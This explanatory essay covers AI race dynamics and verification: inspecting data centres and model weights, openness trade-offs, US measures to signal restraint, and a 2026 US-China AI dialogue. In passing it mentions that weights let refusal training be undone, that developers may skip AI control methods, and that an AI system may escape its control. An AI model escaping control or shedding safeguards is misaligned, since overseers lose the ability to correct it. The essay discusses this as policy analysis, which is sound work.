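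In 1955, for example, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The flights would have made a surprise attack harder to prepare, but they would have helped American bombers find Soviet bases. Khrushchev called the proposal a spying scheme and refused. Iraq made a similar complaint about UN inspectors in the 1990s, and newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

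Missile submarines are easier to inspect safely than data centres. The arms control agreements of the 1970s limited the number of launch tubes, which satellites could count while the submarines were being built or were in port. Knowing that number did not help an enemy find the submarines at sea. A data centre stays in one place, so a rival given a list of sites to inspect also learns where to attack.

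Suppose an attacker knows the location of half of a rival's computing power and can destroy all of it. At the growth rate used earlier, the rival recovers in about five and a half months. If the rival then declares enough sites to bring the total to 95%, the longest possible delay becomes

$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln 4.5} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

That could decide an AI race, so the inspection meant to reassure the attacker would also have made an attack more attractive.

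Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring them reveals little. Declaring small backup sites that hold copies of the weights involves a much worse trade-off, because the host has most reason to hide these sites and inspectors most need to know about them, since one could hold a secret project. Visitors to any site could also learn which cooling or power equipment to target for sabotage.

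Model weights pose a different problem, because an inspector could copy them. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. Inspectors who found a model safe would therefore need proof that its owner had not altered it since.

A developer could share a hash of a model's weights, which would change if the weights did. Both sides would have to trust the machine that calculated the hash. A matching hash would show that one model was unaltered, but it would not rule out another model in an undeclared building.

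### What is safest to reveal

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals is plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations. But openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then have to forgo any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance.

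*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how developers in such a race might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while others test ways of controlling a system, or reject control methods that use a lot of computing power. Sharing a safety method makes it easier for everyone to be cautious, whereas sharing a training method may only help the follower catch up.

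Bostrom also expects the short-term effects of wider openness to be mostly good, and he thinks sharing the technology makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise it. A government that feared domination might therefore welcome the close competition that worries him. But a government's promise about its goals is useful only if its rival believes it.

### Ways to show restraint

Patell and Guest also assess ways for the United States to make a promise of restraint believable. A believable promise would correspond to lower enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, because rivals would have less to fear from a US victory.

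Patell and Guest show that the United States could not prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. Suppose it would lose 45 units in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 100 from domination. A government with no wish to dominate would sacrifice up to 45 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 145, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate later. An adversary that saw the sacrifice could not tell which kind of government had made it.

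A penalty for breaking a promise is better, because only a government that dominates others has to pay it. In the same example it would have to exceed 100, which is more than a damaged reputation is likely to cost. Patell and Guest therefore consider several other measures:

| Measure | How it could reassure an adversary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials repeat their assurances and learn whether the other side believes them | Talk is cheap, and intentions may change with power |
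| AI models that respect sovereignty | The models refuse to help undermine another country | Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably |
| Limits built into chips | The hardware blocks threatening capabilities | The technology may take years, and general research could still produce weapons |
| Leaders with a record of restraint | Their past suggests how they would use power | Leaders can change their minds or leave office |
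| More power for Congress over first strikes | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | A quick or covert attack might escape the rules |
| Chips kept in another country | The host can seize or destroy them if the United States breaks its word | A dominant state might retake them or not need them |
| Weapons that work only in defence | Their owner cannot use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and the owner may have other weapons |
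| Automatic penalties | A first strike disables important American assets | Forged evidence could trigger them |

Patell and Guest think none of the measures available soon would be enough alone, though several together might be. Even then, the details could make them ineffective. For example, a 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

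Keeping chips abroad is one of the more promising ideas. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so the United States would lose little while it kept its promise. But the risk of losing the chips would deter it from breaking that promise only if they were worth more to it than domination, and a country with powerful AI might soon build many more. The United States is very unlikely to accept this measure today, or either of the two below it in the table.

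Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the council voted to stop them. European governments used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that even automatic penalties can depend on other governments to enforce them.

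Some signals could backfire. If the Defense Department announced rules for secret AI-designed weapons, an adversary might conclude that such weapons were close. To prove that it had no dangerous models, the United States would have to let inspectors examine its known systems and search for unknown ones, which would expose model weights and data centres.

### The US-China dialogue

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced two much less intrusive first steps, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting of the dialogue would take place by November, but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

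In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel should let either side quickly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

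Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the talks did not mention the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

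Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a formal session of the dialogue, but Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Competition continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

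The dialogue largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. A government can warn that an AI system has escaped its control without revealing where its other data centres are, and it can explain how it tests models without handing over their weights. Sharing test methods also resembles the openness about safety that Bostrom favours. If the channel works, it could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

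The channel would do much less to ease the fear of a secret intelligence explosion. Neither government has publicly agreed to tell the other how much of its AI research is automated, or to let inspectors check. A government that was hiding such a project could use the channel to deny it.
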